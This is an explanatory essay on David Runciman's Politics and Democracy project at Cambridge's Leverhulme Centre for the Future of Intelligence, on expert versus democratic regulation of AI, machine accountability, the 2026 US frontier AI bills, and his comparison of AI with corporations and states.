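# David Runciman's role at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

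## The founding of the centre and Runciman's place in it, 2015 to 2016

David Runciman is a British political theorist and a former head of the politics department at the University of Cambridge. Between 2016 and March 2020 he led the Politics and Democracy project at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a Cambridge-led research centre that studies how artificial intelligence (AI) may affect human life in the near and distant future. The project was about whether democratic institutions can govern AI and whether a machine can be politically answerable for its decisions. Runciman has also compared AI with states and corporations, which he treats as older artificial agents, meaning things people made that take decisions and act in their own name. The longest version of that comparison is in his 2023 book *The Handover*.

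Runciman ran one of the centre's research projects. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, held the grant and directed the centre.

### The grant and the bid

The Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation that pays for academic research, funded the centre. Its board chose the first four Leverhulme Research Centres in late 2015, each of which could receive up to £10 million over ten years. The Leverhulme Trust (2016) announced them in its January newsletter: climate change mitigation at Sheffield, forensic science at Dundee, functional materials at Liverpool, and the future of intelligence at Cambridge. These grants were very large for the Trust, which put its total awards for the year at about £110 million. A typical research project on the same list received between £100,000 and £300,000.

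The University of Cambridge (2015) announced the award on 3 December 2015 and gave part of the credit for the proposal to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute that investigates threats to humanity's future such as disease, war, climate change and new technology. The Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), where Runciman was then directing two projects, also contributed to the bid.

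Accounts of CRASSH's contribution vary a little. The university described it as a supporter of the new centre, while CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) says the proposal took shape at both institutes. Trinity College, Cambridge, Price's own college, went further in *Pioneering intelligent futures*, writing that the two had "played pivotal roles". Price himself said that a bid of this ambition "could not have been achieved without CRASSH's vision and expertise". So Runciman worked in one of the two places that produced the proposal, but his connection to it is circumstantial, since none of these notices mentions him.

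The bidders wanted the new centre to be broader than CSER. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) set out the plan in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, written for readers of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The core of the work would be the long-term safe and beneficial development of AI. CSER concentrated on catastrophe and on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), but the new centre would also study nearer-term problems, such as lethal autonomous weapons, and a range of philosophical and practical questions.

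The centre's remit was wide enough to include political theory, but the themes that Ó hÉigeartaigh picked out for the university's announcement in December 2015 did not include democracy. They were different kinds of intelligence, the responsible development of technology, and autonomous weapons and drones. A launch notice from the University of Cambridge (2016), dated 18 October, included "the implications of AI for democracy" among the topics of the first research phase. The politics project, and Runciman with it, may have joined after the Trust had awarded the money, but this is only a guess. A press notice covers only part of a proposal, so a strand on democracy could have been there from the start.

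### Who ran the centre, and how

Four universities took part. Ó hÉigeartaigh described Cambridge as the leader, under Price and the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani, with what he called "spokes" at the other three: Nick Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. Price had the title of Academic Director and Ghahramani that of Deputy Director. Bostrom brought in the Future of Humanity Institute, which, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015), was the largest institute in the world working on smarter-than-human AI. (Oxford later dropped out of the centre's description of itself. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *About the project* gives only Imperial and Berkeley as spokes.)

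The first task after the award was to hire an executive director, a post that Ó hÉigeartaigh expected to be very influential. Stephen Cave got the job, and the university reported his arrival on 4 July 2016 in *Award winning writer will oversee Artificial Intelligence research collaboration*.

The centre opened on 19 October 2016 with a speech by the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. It belonged administratively to Cambridge's School of Arts and Humanities, its director was a philosopher, and one of its sponsors was a humanities institute, so a professor of politics such as Runciman was not out of place there.

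The centre organised its research by project. It planned seven for the first three-year phase, according to the University of Cambridge's launch report, *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. Price later counted ten in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, written for philosophers of science. Most of these spanned more than one institution or had outside partners. Some were technical, such as the work on aligning AI systems with human values. Others, including the one on AI and democracy, belonged mainly to the social sciences and humanities. Every project had an academic leader, and most employed at least one postdoctoral researcher. Ó hÉigeartaigh had forecast about ten postdoctoral posts in all, spread over the four universities and other places, with research beginning around April 2017.

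Price also intended the projects to draw researchers from many fields into thinking about AI, and called them the "root structure" of a new community. On that account, a project leader was partly a recruiter with standing in their own discipline, who could interest colleagues in a subject that few of them had yet considered.

Adrian Weller, a machine learning researcher and Executive Fellow of the centre, was another leader from the same autumn. He took charge of the project on trust and transparency, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre for the Future* (2016). The project grew out of a wider interest in the social implications of AI. Runciman held a comparable position, directing one strand of the centre's work while keeping his chair and his department.

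### What Runciman's title was

The centre's archive of finished work, *Completed Projects*, lists Runciman as "Project Leader, 2016 - March 2020". The page for his project, *Politics and Democracy*, has the same title and dates and no other staff title.

Two other academics in the archive, Anna Alexandrova and Stephen John, have the same title and dates as Runciman, so it is unlikely that March 2020 marks a decision of his own. Most probably, a whole round of projects closed together. Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected research posts to begin in April 2017, and the centre advertised at least one of its posts as a three-year appointment. If the research posts began then and ran for three years, they would have ended in March 2020.

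The centre's archive does not give Runciman the title of founder; Price is the only person there with "Founder" in his title. A University of Cambridge staff profile, *Sean O hEigeartaigh*, calls Ó hÉigeartaigh a cofounder, which is consistent with the 2015 announcements that credit him with work on the proposal. Neither the university's announcement nor Ó hÉigeartaigh's longer notice, which covers the leadership at all four universities, mentions Runciman.

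It is slightly less clear whether Runciman was a "principal investigator", the usual term for the academic who holds a research grant and is responsible for it. The Trust named only Price as the holder of the award, but it printed one name for each of the four new centres, so its list does not show whether anyone else signed the Cambridge application. Large bids usually have co-investigators, and Runciman could have been one. The full list of applicants would settle this. Without it, "project leader" is the accurate description, and the centre itself uses that term.

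### Two projects with similar names

As far as the centre's own pages show, Runciman, a professor of politics, did not run Policy and Responsible Innovation, one of the centre's first projects. It is easy to confuse with Politics and Democracy, another of the first projects, because both dealt with the regulation of AI.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's page for its *Policy and Responsible Innovation* project lists only one staff title, "Associate Director (Research Strategy) | Programme Director", which belongs to Ó hÉigeartaigh in the archive. He therefore very probably led the project, though the title describes his rank in the centre as a whole, and an archived page may show the staff from a project's last months rather than its first. The subject was certainly his, since he had named the responsible development of technology as one of the centre's themes on the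 day of the announcement.

The policy project grew out of an open letter from a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, in which researchers and industry figures called for work on AI's benefits to society as well as its capabilities. The project was meant to draw lessons from other industries, which had tried to build that sort of responsibility into their research with mixed results. Its other questions were how companies could weigh short-term commercial pressure against long-term concerns, and how technologists and policymakers could pursue shared goals.

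Charlotte Stix worked on the project as a research associate, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Charlotte Stix*. *Research Associate*, an advertisement for a three-year post on the project, invited applicants from science and technology studies, public policy, political science, computer science, economics and law, and asked for an interest in dealing with policymakers and technologists.

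The two projects differ most clearly on regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh's was meant to help governments and companies make good rules for AI, on the assumption that they would have to make them. Runciman's was about whether such rules should come from experts or from democratic politics, and what democracies might lose by leaving the job to experts. That is a question of political theory, and the answer may be that good advice, which is what work like Ó hÉigeartaigh's produces, is not enough.

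A third project, Agents and Persons, was closer to Runciman's own interests than the policy work. It looked at corporations and nations as possible models for machine agents. The centre's page for the project lists Price and the philosopher Karina Vold as staff.

### Why a political theorist

The centre's announcements do not explain why it chose Runciman, but his research was a clear fit. The University of Cambridge's *Professor David Runciman* lists his research interests as the history of democracy, theories of the state and of political representation, and the role of technology in democratic politics. Representation here means one party speaking or acting for another, as an elected member does for voters. Working out whether a machine could act on behalf of citizens first requires a theory of representation, a subject Runciman had studied for years. He had also addressed technology in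 his inaugural lecture as a professor, which dealt with how the internet had changed politics and political theory.

He was also well placed in the university. He headed the Department of Politics and International Studies from October 2014 to October 2018, a period that included the centre's launch and first two years. At CRASSH he directed Technology and Democracy from 2014 to 2017 and Conspiracy and Democracy from 2013 to 2018, according to CRASSH's *David Runciman*. He seems to have shared both jobs, since the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *David Runciman* describes him as co-director of Technology and Democracy, and openDemocracy's *David Runciman* describes him as co-director of Conspiracy and Democracy.

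The Leverhulme Trust also funded Conspiracy and Democracy, a project on conspiracy theories that Runciman was directing at Cambridge almost three years before the Trust announced the AI centre. A description of him as the director of a Leverhulme project in 2013 or 2014 refers to this earlier work and is not evidence of who founded CFI.

He may also have had limited time for AI. When the centre opened in October 2016, he was running a large department and, with colleagues, two other research projects, which made Politics and Democracy his fourth concurrent post.

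## The Politics and Democracy project, 2016 to 2020

The Politics and Democracy project started from two broad questions: what kind of politics could control AI, and what kind AI might produce. Leverhulme CFI divided the work into two related strands, one on institutions and one on machines.

### Whether democracies can govern AI

The centre expected a long transition to AI and named electoral time-frames and the constraints of public opinion as two things that might stop democracies from managing it well. It did not explain how, but a politician who funds precautions today may be out of office before anyone benefits. Governments also can't move far from public opinion, and the public may be indifferent to a risk that hasn't yet hurt anybody.

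A possible remedy was technocratic regulation, in which appointed experts make rules at some distance from voters and elected politicians. The project was also meant to examine the harm this would do to democratic politics, including public confidence in democratic institutions. A regulator could make sound decisions about AI and still weaken democracy if people came to think that elections no longer settled anything important. For this work the centre planned to draw on institutional design, network analysis and research on the public understanding of science.

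The case for experts is strongest when it limits what they decide. An essay in The Market for Ideas describes a "means-based technocracy", in which experts are shielded from politics but work towards objectives that a democracy has chosen. Many central banks work roughly this way, with the government setting an inflation target and the bank choosing the interest rate. Experts in this model need to know how to achieve those objectives, but nobody has to believe that they know what is good for everyone.

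AI also changes quickly, and legislators often understand it poorly. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy organisation Fathom, complained in remarks published by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law can. He wanted a market of independent verifiers instead of fixed rules. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, the US senator Adam Schiff (2026) called himself "far from an expert" after four years of learning about AI from researchers and companies, and doubted that all his colleagues had made the same effort.

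Defenders of democratic control reply that means and ends don't separate so neatly. Mathias Risse's *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy* starts from Langdon Winner's classic argument that technology is not neutral, because a device or system can establish a pattern of power. Traffic infrastructure can help many people and also keep part of the population in subordination. If AI is like that, a technical standard for it partly determines who gains and who loses, and an engineer has no more right to decide that than anyone else. Experts also make mistakes, and a body shielded from politics is deliberately made harder to remove than a government, which voters can throw out without first proving it wrong.

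A country could accept much of both arguments by letting politicians decide how much risk to run and experts decide how to measure it. It would be hard to agree on which decisions are political and which are technical. How fast AI should be developed looks like a technical question, but it is also political because it will affect some people's jobs.

### Whether a machine can answer for a decision

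The project's other line of inquiry drew on political and moral philosophy, especially theories of representation. The centre first asked whether machines can be politically answerable for their decisions in the way human agents traditionally have been and, if not, where accountability must lie as systems do more of the work of government. It also asked whether a machine could be a principal (the party on whose behalf something is done) or an agent (the party that does it) in representative politics, and what elected representatives would then be for. The centre also considered corporate decision-making as a possible model for understanding AI.

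Suppose a government department uses an automated system to decide claims for a disability benefit. The system refuses a woman's claim because it has confused her with someone who has a similar name and a good salary, and she asks why.

An engineer at the company that built the system may be able to find the salary record that decided her case. A civil servant can tell her what the income limit is and why it exists. The minister can explain why the department bought the system, probably to save money. But nobody weighed her claim, so nobody can give her their reason for refusing it, as a human caseworker could. The caseworker would have to say "I thought you earned too much", and she could then prove the caseworker wrong. A language model could write her a fluent letter of explanation, but the letter might not describe how the system reached its decision.

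Deciding who should lose their job is no easier. The civil servant may only have forwarded the result. The department can end the company's contract, and voters can remove the minister at the next election, though one wrongful refusal will hardly affect the vote. The department can also switch the system off. That would prevent further errors, but it isn't a punishment in the ordinary sense, because the system has no salary or reputation to lose and the prospect of removal never made it more careful.

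Political accountability means that decision-makers have to explain their decisions to the people affected, who can sanction or remove them. If the department's only answer is "the machine", the claimant gets no such explanation and has no one to sanction. She knows what caused the refusal, but there is nobody who owed her a correct decision and faces consequences for getting it wrong.

Bureaucracies seem to have had this problem long before computers. A clerk who applies a bad rule often can't justify it either, and large organisations have always tended to lose track of who is responsible. But the clerk could have noticed the wrong name, and a superior could ask why she didn't. Automation can remove the last person in a position to object. Bringing back a human reviewer helps only if the reviewer has the time and authority to overrule the system, because otherwise the reviewer is mostly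 there to take the blame.

According to *AI Seminar Summary Note March 2024* (2024), participants at a British seminar on AI in public life thought that existing democratic principles, such as the rule that public power should serve proper purposes, could apply to AI systems. But they found it difficult to work out how to apply those principles to a specific system in a specific setting.

The benefit system is an agent in a weak sense, since it acts for the department. The department acts for the minister, who answers to parliament, whose members represent the voters, including the claimant. This kind of delegation depends on each party being able to question and replace the next. A department can replace its software fairly easily, but questioning it is harder.

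The idea of a machine as principal is stranger. Somebody would have to represent the machine, as a member of parliament represents a constituent, and the machine would need interests of its own that this person could serve well or badly. The benefit case doesn't require that, but the elected representative still has a large role in it. The claimant can take the refusal of her claim to her member of parliament, who can ask the minister in public why the department relies on the system.

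### *How Democracy Ends*

Runciman published *How Democracy Ends* in May 2018, about halfway through the project. It has chapters on three ways democracy could end, which are coups, catastrophes and technological takeover, and one on whether something better could replace it. According to a review in the New Statesman, he treats none of the three as inevitable. The review also describes his view that information technology has made the media a battleground for forces that elected governments cannot control and only partly understand.

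In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Runciman said that people would not recognise the end of democracy in a single event. A gradual transfer of decisions to machines would fit that description well, since voters would not lose control on any particular day.

Runciman had doubts about direct democracy as well as experts. According to the Cato Institute's review of his book *How Democracy Ends*, he argues that referendums provide only the appearance of democracy, and that elected representatives can manage voters' inconsistent or unrealistic demands. He admits that this gives more power to politicians and experts. The review quotes him as writing, "The threat to democracy is not manipulation. It is mindlessness." On this reading, pure democracy and technology both contribute to this mindlessness.

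The book considers three alternatives to democracy, which his interviewer in Valley News listed as pragmatic authoritarianism roughly on the Chinese model, epistocracy (rule by enlightened elites) and "liberated technology". Epistocracy is the closest of these to expert regulation, and both raise the worry that if specialists share a bias, protecting them from political control also protects the bias. But someone can reject epistocracy completely and still want a specialist agency to test AI models, provided that elected politicians set the agency's aims and can change them.

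In The Economist's *The death of democracy and birth of an unknown beast*, Runciman was more hopeful about technology than the title suggests. He said that digital technology had barely changed the way people do politics, and that it "could still set us free". He saw huge risks and huge possible gains, and thought politics itself was the main obstacle to a better politics.

It is not clear whether the book mentions the centre, though the acknowledgements would probably show whether it does. The closest link between the two is a note at the end of an essay that Runciman wrote for Cambridge's alumni magazine shortly before the book was published. The note announces the book and then describes him as leader of the centre's "democracy research strand", but does not connect the two. Runciman said in the Los Angeles Review of Books interview that the book came out of thoughts provoked by Donald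 Trump's election. It is therefore safest to treat the book as his own work on themes that the project shared.

### What came out of the project

The public record contains very little about the project. Its page at Leverhulme CFI lists no researchers besides Runciman and no workshops, papers or recordings. Most of the centre's projects employed at least one postdoctoral researcher, so either this one had none or the archive omits them.

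Runciman did give a talk on a closely related subject, *States, corporations, thinking machines*, at a machine learning conference (Runciman, 2017). The accompanying biography mentions his interest in the effects on democracy of "franchising out decisions to machines", which is very close to the project's question about accountability. But the conference introduced him as head of Cambridge's politics department and did not mention the centre, so the talk is at best circumstantial evidence of the project's work.

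The best evidence that the project led to further research comes from the Bennett School, a public policy school at Cambridge. The school says its research on technology and democracy builds on work done at CRASSH and at the centre, but it doesn't identify that work or name Runciman's project. The research covers the changing character of elections, the power of big technology companies and how non-democratic regimes, particularly China, deal with similar challenges. These topics are not closely related to the question of whether a machine can answer for a decision.

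Other projects at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, including Agents and Persons and one on the prospects for regulating autonomous weapons, covered related topics, but their papers and events are not evidence of what Politics and Democracy did. The project may have produced conversations and drafts that never reached a website, but on the available evidence, its list of questions is the most substantial thing that survives.

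### The two questions and the US bills of 2026

Those questions have since become more practical. In December 2026, members of the US Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, the most advanced models. Runciman's project had closed more than six years earlier, and he did not apply its questions to these bills himself.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of which is law. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara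 Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use.

All three combine democratic and technocratic regulation, since elected politicians would write the law and specialists would do the testing. They differ in how accountable the specialists would be to voters. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent verification organisations. SAFE has the government do the testing and lets the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss, block a release, so people who objected to a decision would know which politicians to blame.

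The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on an earlier proposed framework, leaves the choice between private and government testing to policymakers. It notes that, with only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. It also warns that a testing requirement is effective only to the extent that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the staff and tools to keep up with new releases. If CAISI fell behind, approvals would mean little, and the public could lose confidence in the way the Cambridge project had in mind, just as easily as if technocracy were too strong.

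SAFE also shows how quickly a technical power becomes political. CAISI could require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research and development. A ban would affect national wealth and military power, and it isn't obvious that technical staff should decide on it, however good they are at measuring capabilities. A defender of the bill could answer that Congress would have chosen to delegate this power and could take it back.

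The evidence on whether legislatures are too slow is mixed. The original FRONTIER Act took seven weeks to go from discussion draft to introduced bill in the summer of 2026, which *Congress moves at tech pace* presented as somewhat surprising. But introducing a bill is easier than passing it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The Congress in which Schiff introduced his bill ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse.

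SAFE would also add a delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill passed, but most other measures would start 18 months later. Even if the new Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028, in the middle of a presidential campaign. Hashim and colleagues regard this delay as the bill's biggest problem.

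Public opinion, however, looks like less of a constraint than the project's description implied. A poll for Hashim and colleagues' newsletter, *Transformer*, found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown in AI. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking Senate leaders for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. But these demands followed a summer of AI incidents, so they don't show that voters would support costly precautions before anything has gone wrong, which is the harder test for a democracy.

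SAFE addresses answerability most directly. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and a company could not escape liability by showing that nobody there intended the action. The sponsors also want civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Liability may matter more than the penalties. In its comments on the earlier framework, the Institute for Security and Technology argued that liability for severe harm is what gives the other obligations consequences, and that the hard part is turning the principle into a workable standard.

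None of this would do much for the woman whose benefit claim the system refused. The bills are about frontier models, and the department's software may not be one. Even if it were, a court would have to decide whether the refusal was an unintended action by the model or a foreseeable result of the department's choice to let it decide claims. She might eventually get compensation, but she would still have to ask the minister why the department used the system at all.

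## AI compared with corporations and states, 2017 to 2021

Runciman compared AI with corporations and states in a conference talk in December 2017, then in a magazine essay, a podcast and a master's course over roughly the next three years. His main point was that people have lived with artificial decision-makers for centuries, and that this experience should guide what they expect from AI.

### The NIPS talk and the centre

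Runciman gave the talk "States, corporations, thinking machines" on 7 December at a symposium on kinds of intelligence. The symposium was part of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS), a large annual meeting of machine learning researchers, in Long Beach, California. According to CBMM's *Kinds of intelligence* (2017), a programme published by a research centre at MIT, he had 35 minutes in the evening session. He then joined the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Zoubin Ghahramani on a panel about whether researchers should prioritise human-like AI.

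Four of the symposium's five organisers had ties to the centre. Ghahramani was its deputy director, and Adrian Weller led its project on trust and transparency. José Hernández-Orallo, of the Technical University of Valencia, listed the centre as his second affiliation in the opening slides (NIPS, *Kinds of Intelligence*, 2017). He was a fellow there on a project also called Kinds of Intelligence, according to the machine learning podcast episode *Kinds of Intelligence w/ Jose Hernandez-Orallo* (TWIML). Matthew Crosby of Imperial College London worked on the same project, according to TWIML's *Philosophy of Intelligence with Matthew Crosby* (2017). The fifth organiser, Tomaso Poggio of MIT, had no obvious connection to the centre.

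The centre was closely involved, and colleagues there probably invited Runciman. But the invitation seems to have come through the work on kinds of intelligence rather than his own project on democracy.

CBMM lists slides or a video for most of the other talks but neither for Runciman's. The best guide to what he said is his diary about the trip, published in the London Review of Books on 25 January 2018, in which he mentions that he spoke about corporations at the symposium.

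### From Hobbes to Uber

The oldest source for the comparison is Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), a founding work of modern political philosophy. In its introduction, Hobbes asks why we shouldn't say that machines moved by springs and wheels, such as watches, have an artificial life. He then describes the state as an artificial man that people make for their own protection, bigger and stronger than a natural one. Sovereignty is its soul, officials are its joints, and reward and punishment are its nerves.

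Runciman made this passage the subject of the first week of his master's course. The course outline, the University of Cambridge's *States, Corporations, Robots* (2020), paraphrases Hobbes as claiming that the state is "a kind of robot". On another reading, Hobbes's state is a person only in the sense that a character in a play is one, and the sovereign does all the acting, which would make the state less like a robot. As early as 2000, Runciman had argued with the historian Quentin Skinner about what kind of person Hobbes's state is, and he put both sides of the exchange on the reading list.

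The diary is about corporations and doesn't mention Hobbes. In it, Runciman describes a corporation as an artificial thinking machine that takes in information and produces decisions that can't be reduced to what any of the individuals put in.

For example, suppose a company will launch a driverless taxi only if the taxi is safe, legal and profitable. Its three directors vote on each condition separately.

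| | Safe? | Legal? | Profitable? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority on each condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the company launches the taxi, although every director thinks it shouldn't. Three people in a room would probably notice this, but perhaps nobody would in a large company, where separate departments might judge safety, law and profit.

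In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) cites formal results of this kind, which he and Philip Pettit developed. These results support a modest version of Runciman's claim. The decision to launch isn't any director's opinion, but anyone who knew the votes and the voting rule could work it out. The example therefore doesn't show that the company has a mind of its own.

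It is hard to know whom to punish for a decision that no individual made. Runciman quotes the eighteenth-century jurist Edward Thurlow, who complained that corporations have "neither bodies to be punished nor souls to be condemned". Runciman sees the same complaint in fears about intelligent robots. In both cases, people worry that something without a conscience is making decisions for them and that they can't hold it to account. This worry was also a main subject of his project at the centre.

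Runciman's example is Uber, which he first used in Long Beach because he had to walk half a mile to cross the freeway outside his motel. The service was so efficient that he didn't think about how the company treated its drivers. He wrote that people who dislike Uber try to blame its founder, Travis Kalanick. But Kalanick had already left as chief executive and was about to sell $1.4 billion of shares. The business went on without him, and the next chief executive still had its app, contracts and investors' hopes of growth to work with.

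The example shows that punishing Kalanick doesn't punish Uber, but a city can still punish the company by fining it or taking away its licence. Runciman knew this. He complained that three hundred years of such laws had also produced large numbers of lawyers and accountants to get round them, and very little understanding of how corporations make decisions.

He concluded that the biggest threat to human survival, for the time being, came from corporations, not intelligent robots. Stories about AI usually focused on brilliant people, such as Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind, and brilliant programs, such as its game-playing system AlphaZero. They left out the companies behind both. Runciman wrote that if humanity ends up manufacturing killer robots, it will be because the corporations involved "didn't know how to stop it".

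This is the weakest step in the argument. States control the nuclear weapons and, by Runciman's own account, are artificial agents too, so it is odd to rank corporations above them. An AI system might also do things its maker never wanted, and better control of companies wouldn't necessarily prevent that. It does follow that any attempt to control AI now has to work on the companies that make it, and governments have long found that difficult.

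### The podcast and the master's course

Runciman included states in the comparison again on 22 January 2020, when he appeared on the technology podcast Exponential View. In *Superintelligence Already Rules the World*, the podcast's host, Azeem Azhar (2020), summarised Runciman's view that artificial decision-making machines have existed for hundreds of years and that we call them corporations and states. Azhar's summary is more positive than the diary, and he adds that these machines have hugely accelerated the development of human societies.

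The economist Glen Weyl made the same comparison without alarm at Harvard in 2025. He described superintelligence as "already all around us" in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025). He said these systems let large communities achieve things that individuals can't, and that AI could extend them. Runciman's worry comes from his view that people have never properly controlled corporations, not from the comparison itself.

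The master's course began on 25 January 2021. The University of Cambridge's *MPhil in Politics and International Studies 2020-2021* (2020), a list of modules, names Runciman as the teacher, so he presumably also wrote the unsigned outline. The course belonged to the politics department, and his project at the centre had closed ten months earlier. It was an experiment, and the outline includes a warning to students that there is "not much of a specific literature" on the course's questions. The readings come from the history of political thought, international relations, philosophy and technology studies.

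The outline also states the limits of the comparison more openly than the diary does. States and corporations are much older than computers and aren't necessarily more intelligent than the people in them. They run on constitutions, voting systems, laws and business regulations, which are extremely crude algorithms by modern standards. Yet they have enormous power, far more than AI had, "for now at least".

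These differences make "superintelligence" a poor word for what states and corporations have in common with AI. But they also support Runciman's comparison, because they show that an artificial agent can be dangerous without being clever. A parliament can be less intelligent than its members and still start a war. To be dangerous, an artificial agent needs money, legal authority and people who carry out its decisions. An AI system could get all of these from the company or government that uses it, long before anyone settles whether it is more intelligent than a human.

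### Whether a corporation is an agent at all

This comparison assumes that corporations really are agents. Perhaps "Uber wants to expand" is only shorthand for "Uber's managers want it to expand". In that case these older artificial agents are just people, and we can't learn much about machines from them.

List and Pettit defended the opposite view in *Group Agency* (2011), which was on Runciman's reading list. Under the definition List uses in his 2021 paper, an agent has beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the ability to act on those goals in light of those beliefs, whether or not it has a brain. For example, someone who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen.

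List argues that we have a provisional reason to think firms and states are agents, because social scientists can't make sense of what they do without treating them as having goals. In general, if we can't explain a thing's behaviour without supposing that it has some property, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property. We believe in gravity for the same reason. A crowd of pedestrians isn't an agent, because calling it one explains nothing.

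List goes further than Runciman and suggests that group agents are a special case of AI, with people as the hardware. He credits earlier work on the parallel between the two by the philosopher Migle Laukyte and by the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, who wrote about legal personhood for AI in 1992.

In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez rejects the idea that a corporation is a separate moral agent. He argues that a core argument for this idea rests on the fallacy of division, which assumes that whatever is true of a whole is true of its parts. He also thinks that the idea's defenders misunderstand "as-if" intentions. A thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room to be warm, but nobody holds it morally responsible for the results. Unlike a person, who can sign a contract with their own hand, a company needs somebody else to sign, and that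 person has their own intentions.

The best reply is that blaming individuals sometimes isn't enough. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List, who takes the example from Pettit, thinks the company itself should have been held responsible for its procedures. In *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019), he uses the same reasoning to support civil and even criminal liability for corporations.

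The ferry example is a good argument for making companies pay, but a weaker one for believing that they have intentions, since a court can fine a company without deciding whether it has any. List accepts part of this. He points out that a hurricane can also do damage for which no human is to blame, without being responsible for it.

Philosophers still disagree about whether groups such as corporations are agents. In *From Trust to Corporate Agency*, Jonathan Tallant and Sareh Pouryousefi note that people seem to trust corporations. On most theories of trust, this makes sense only if corporations are moral agents. But people also trust bridges, in a way, so the argument depends heavily on what "trust" means. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Irina Spiegel (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account of how human cooperation evolved, and asks in her subtitle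 whether groups exist at all.

Runciman wrote in the diary that we don't really know whether corporations think. His comparison depends only on the weaker claim that they produce important decisions that no one person controls, which the ferry and taxi examples both support.

### Giving reasons

List thinks that an agent must meet further conditions before anyone can hold it responsible. It has to be able to judge right and wrong and act on that judgement, and it needs the relevant information and control over its choice. A well-run company can meet these conditions through its ethics committee or compliance department. Outsiders can then challenge its conduct and get a reasoned answer, which makes the company what Pettit calls "conversable". List sees no reason in principle why AI couldn't be conversable too, but he didn't claim in 2021 that any system was.

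At NIPS, Runciman watched Hassabis show the audience some of AlphaZero's strangest chess moves, and everyone laughed. Runciman wrote that the computer wasn't joking, and that no machine was then close to comprehending the kinds of communication that people register in an instant. He contrasted chess, which is a problem to be solved, with language, which people use to model the world and to decide which problems are worth solving.

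That was a reasonable view in January 2018, when image-recognition systems could still mistake a turtle for a rifle, but it is badly out of date. By late 2026, language models can hold long conversations on almost any subject, explain jokes, and turn a vague request into working software. They also do a growing share of AI research, including some of the deciding about what to try next.

This makes AI more like a corporation in that anyone can now ask a machine for its reasons, as they can ask a company's press office. Either answer may be no more reliable than the benefit claimant's letter of explanation.

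List wanted regulators to allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system was fit to be held responsible or somebody else took on the responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to his paper, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous when there are other ways to check a system's quality, and that transferring liability works only if we already have good grounds for holding groups responsible. The second objection returns to Runciman's problem, because the party taking on the liability would usually be a company, and the solution for AI could only be as good as our control of companies.

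### People who can refuse

Corporations and states also differ from AI systems in that they act through people, who can refuse. An engineer can resign over an unsafe product, a civil servant can leak a document, and a soldier can decline to fire.

One defence of the comparison is that someone's refusal often changes very little. A company can replace an engineer as easily as Uber replaced Kalanick, and employees can object only to what they know about. In the taxi example, each director had an objection, but the taxi still went on the road. List adds that people who help cause a group's action aren't automatically responsible for it, since they may have contributed unwittingly or against their will.

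But List accepts that a group can't act unless some of its members do, while an AI system can run with little or no human input. If enough soldiers refuse to fire, the state can't shoot anybody, whatever its constitution allows.

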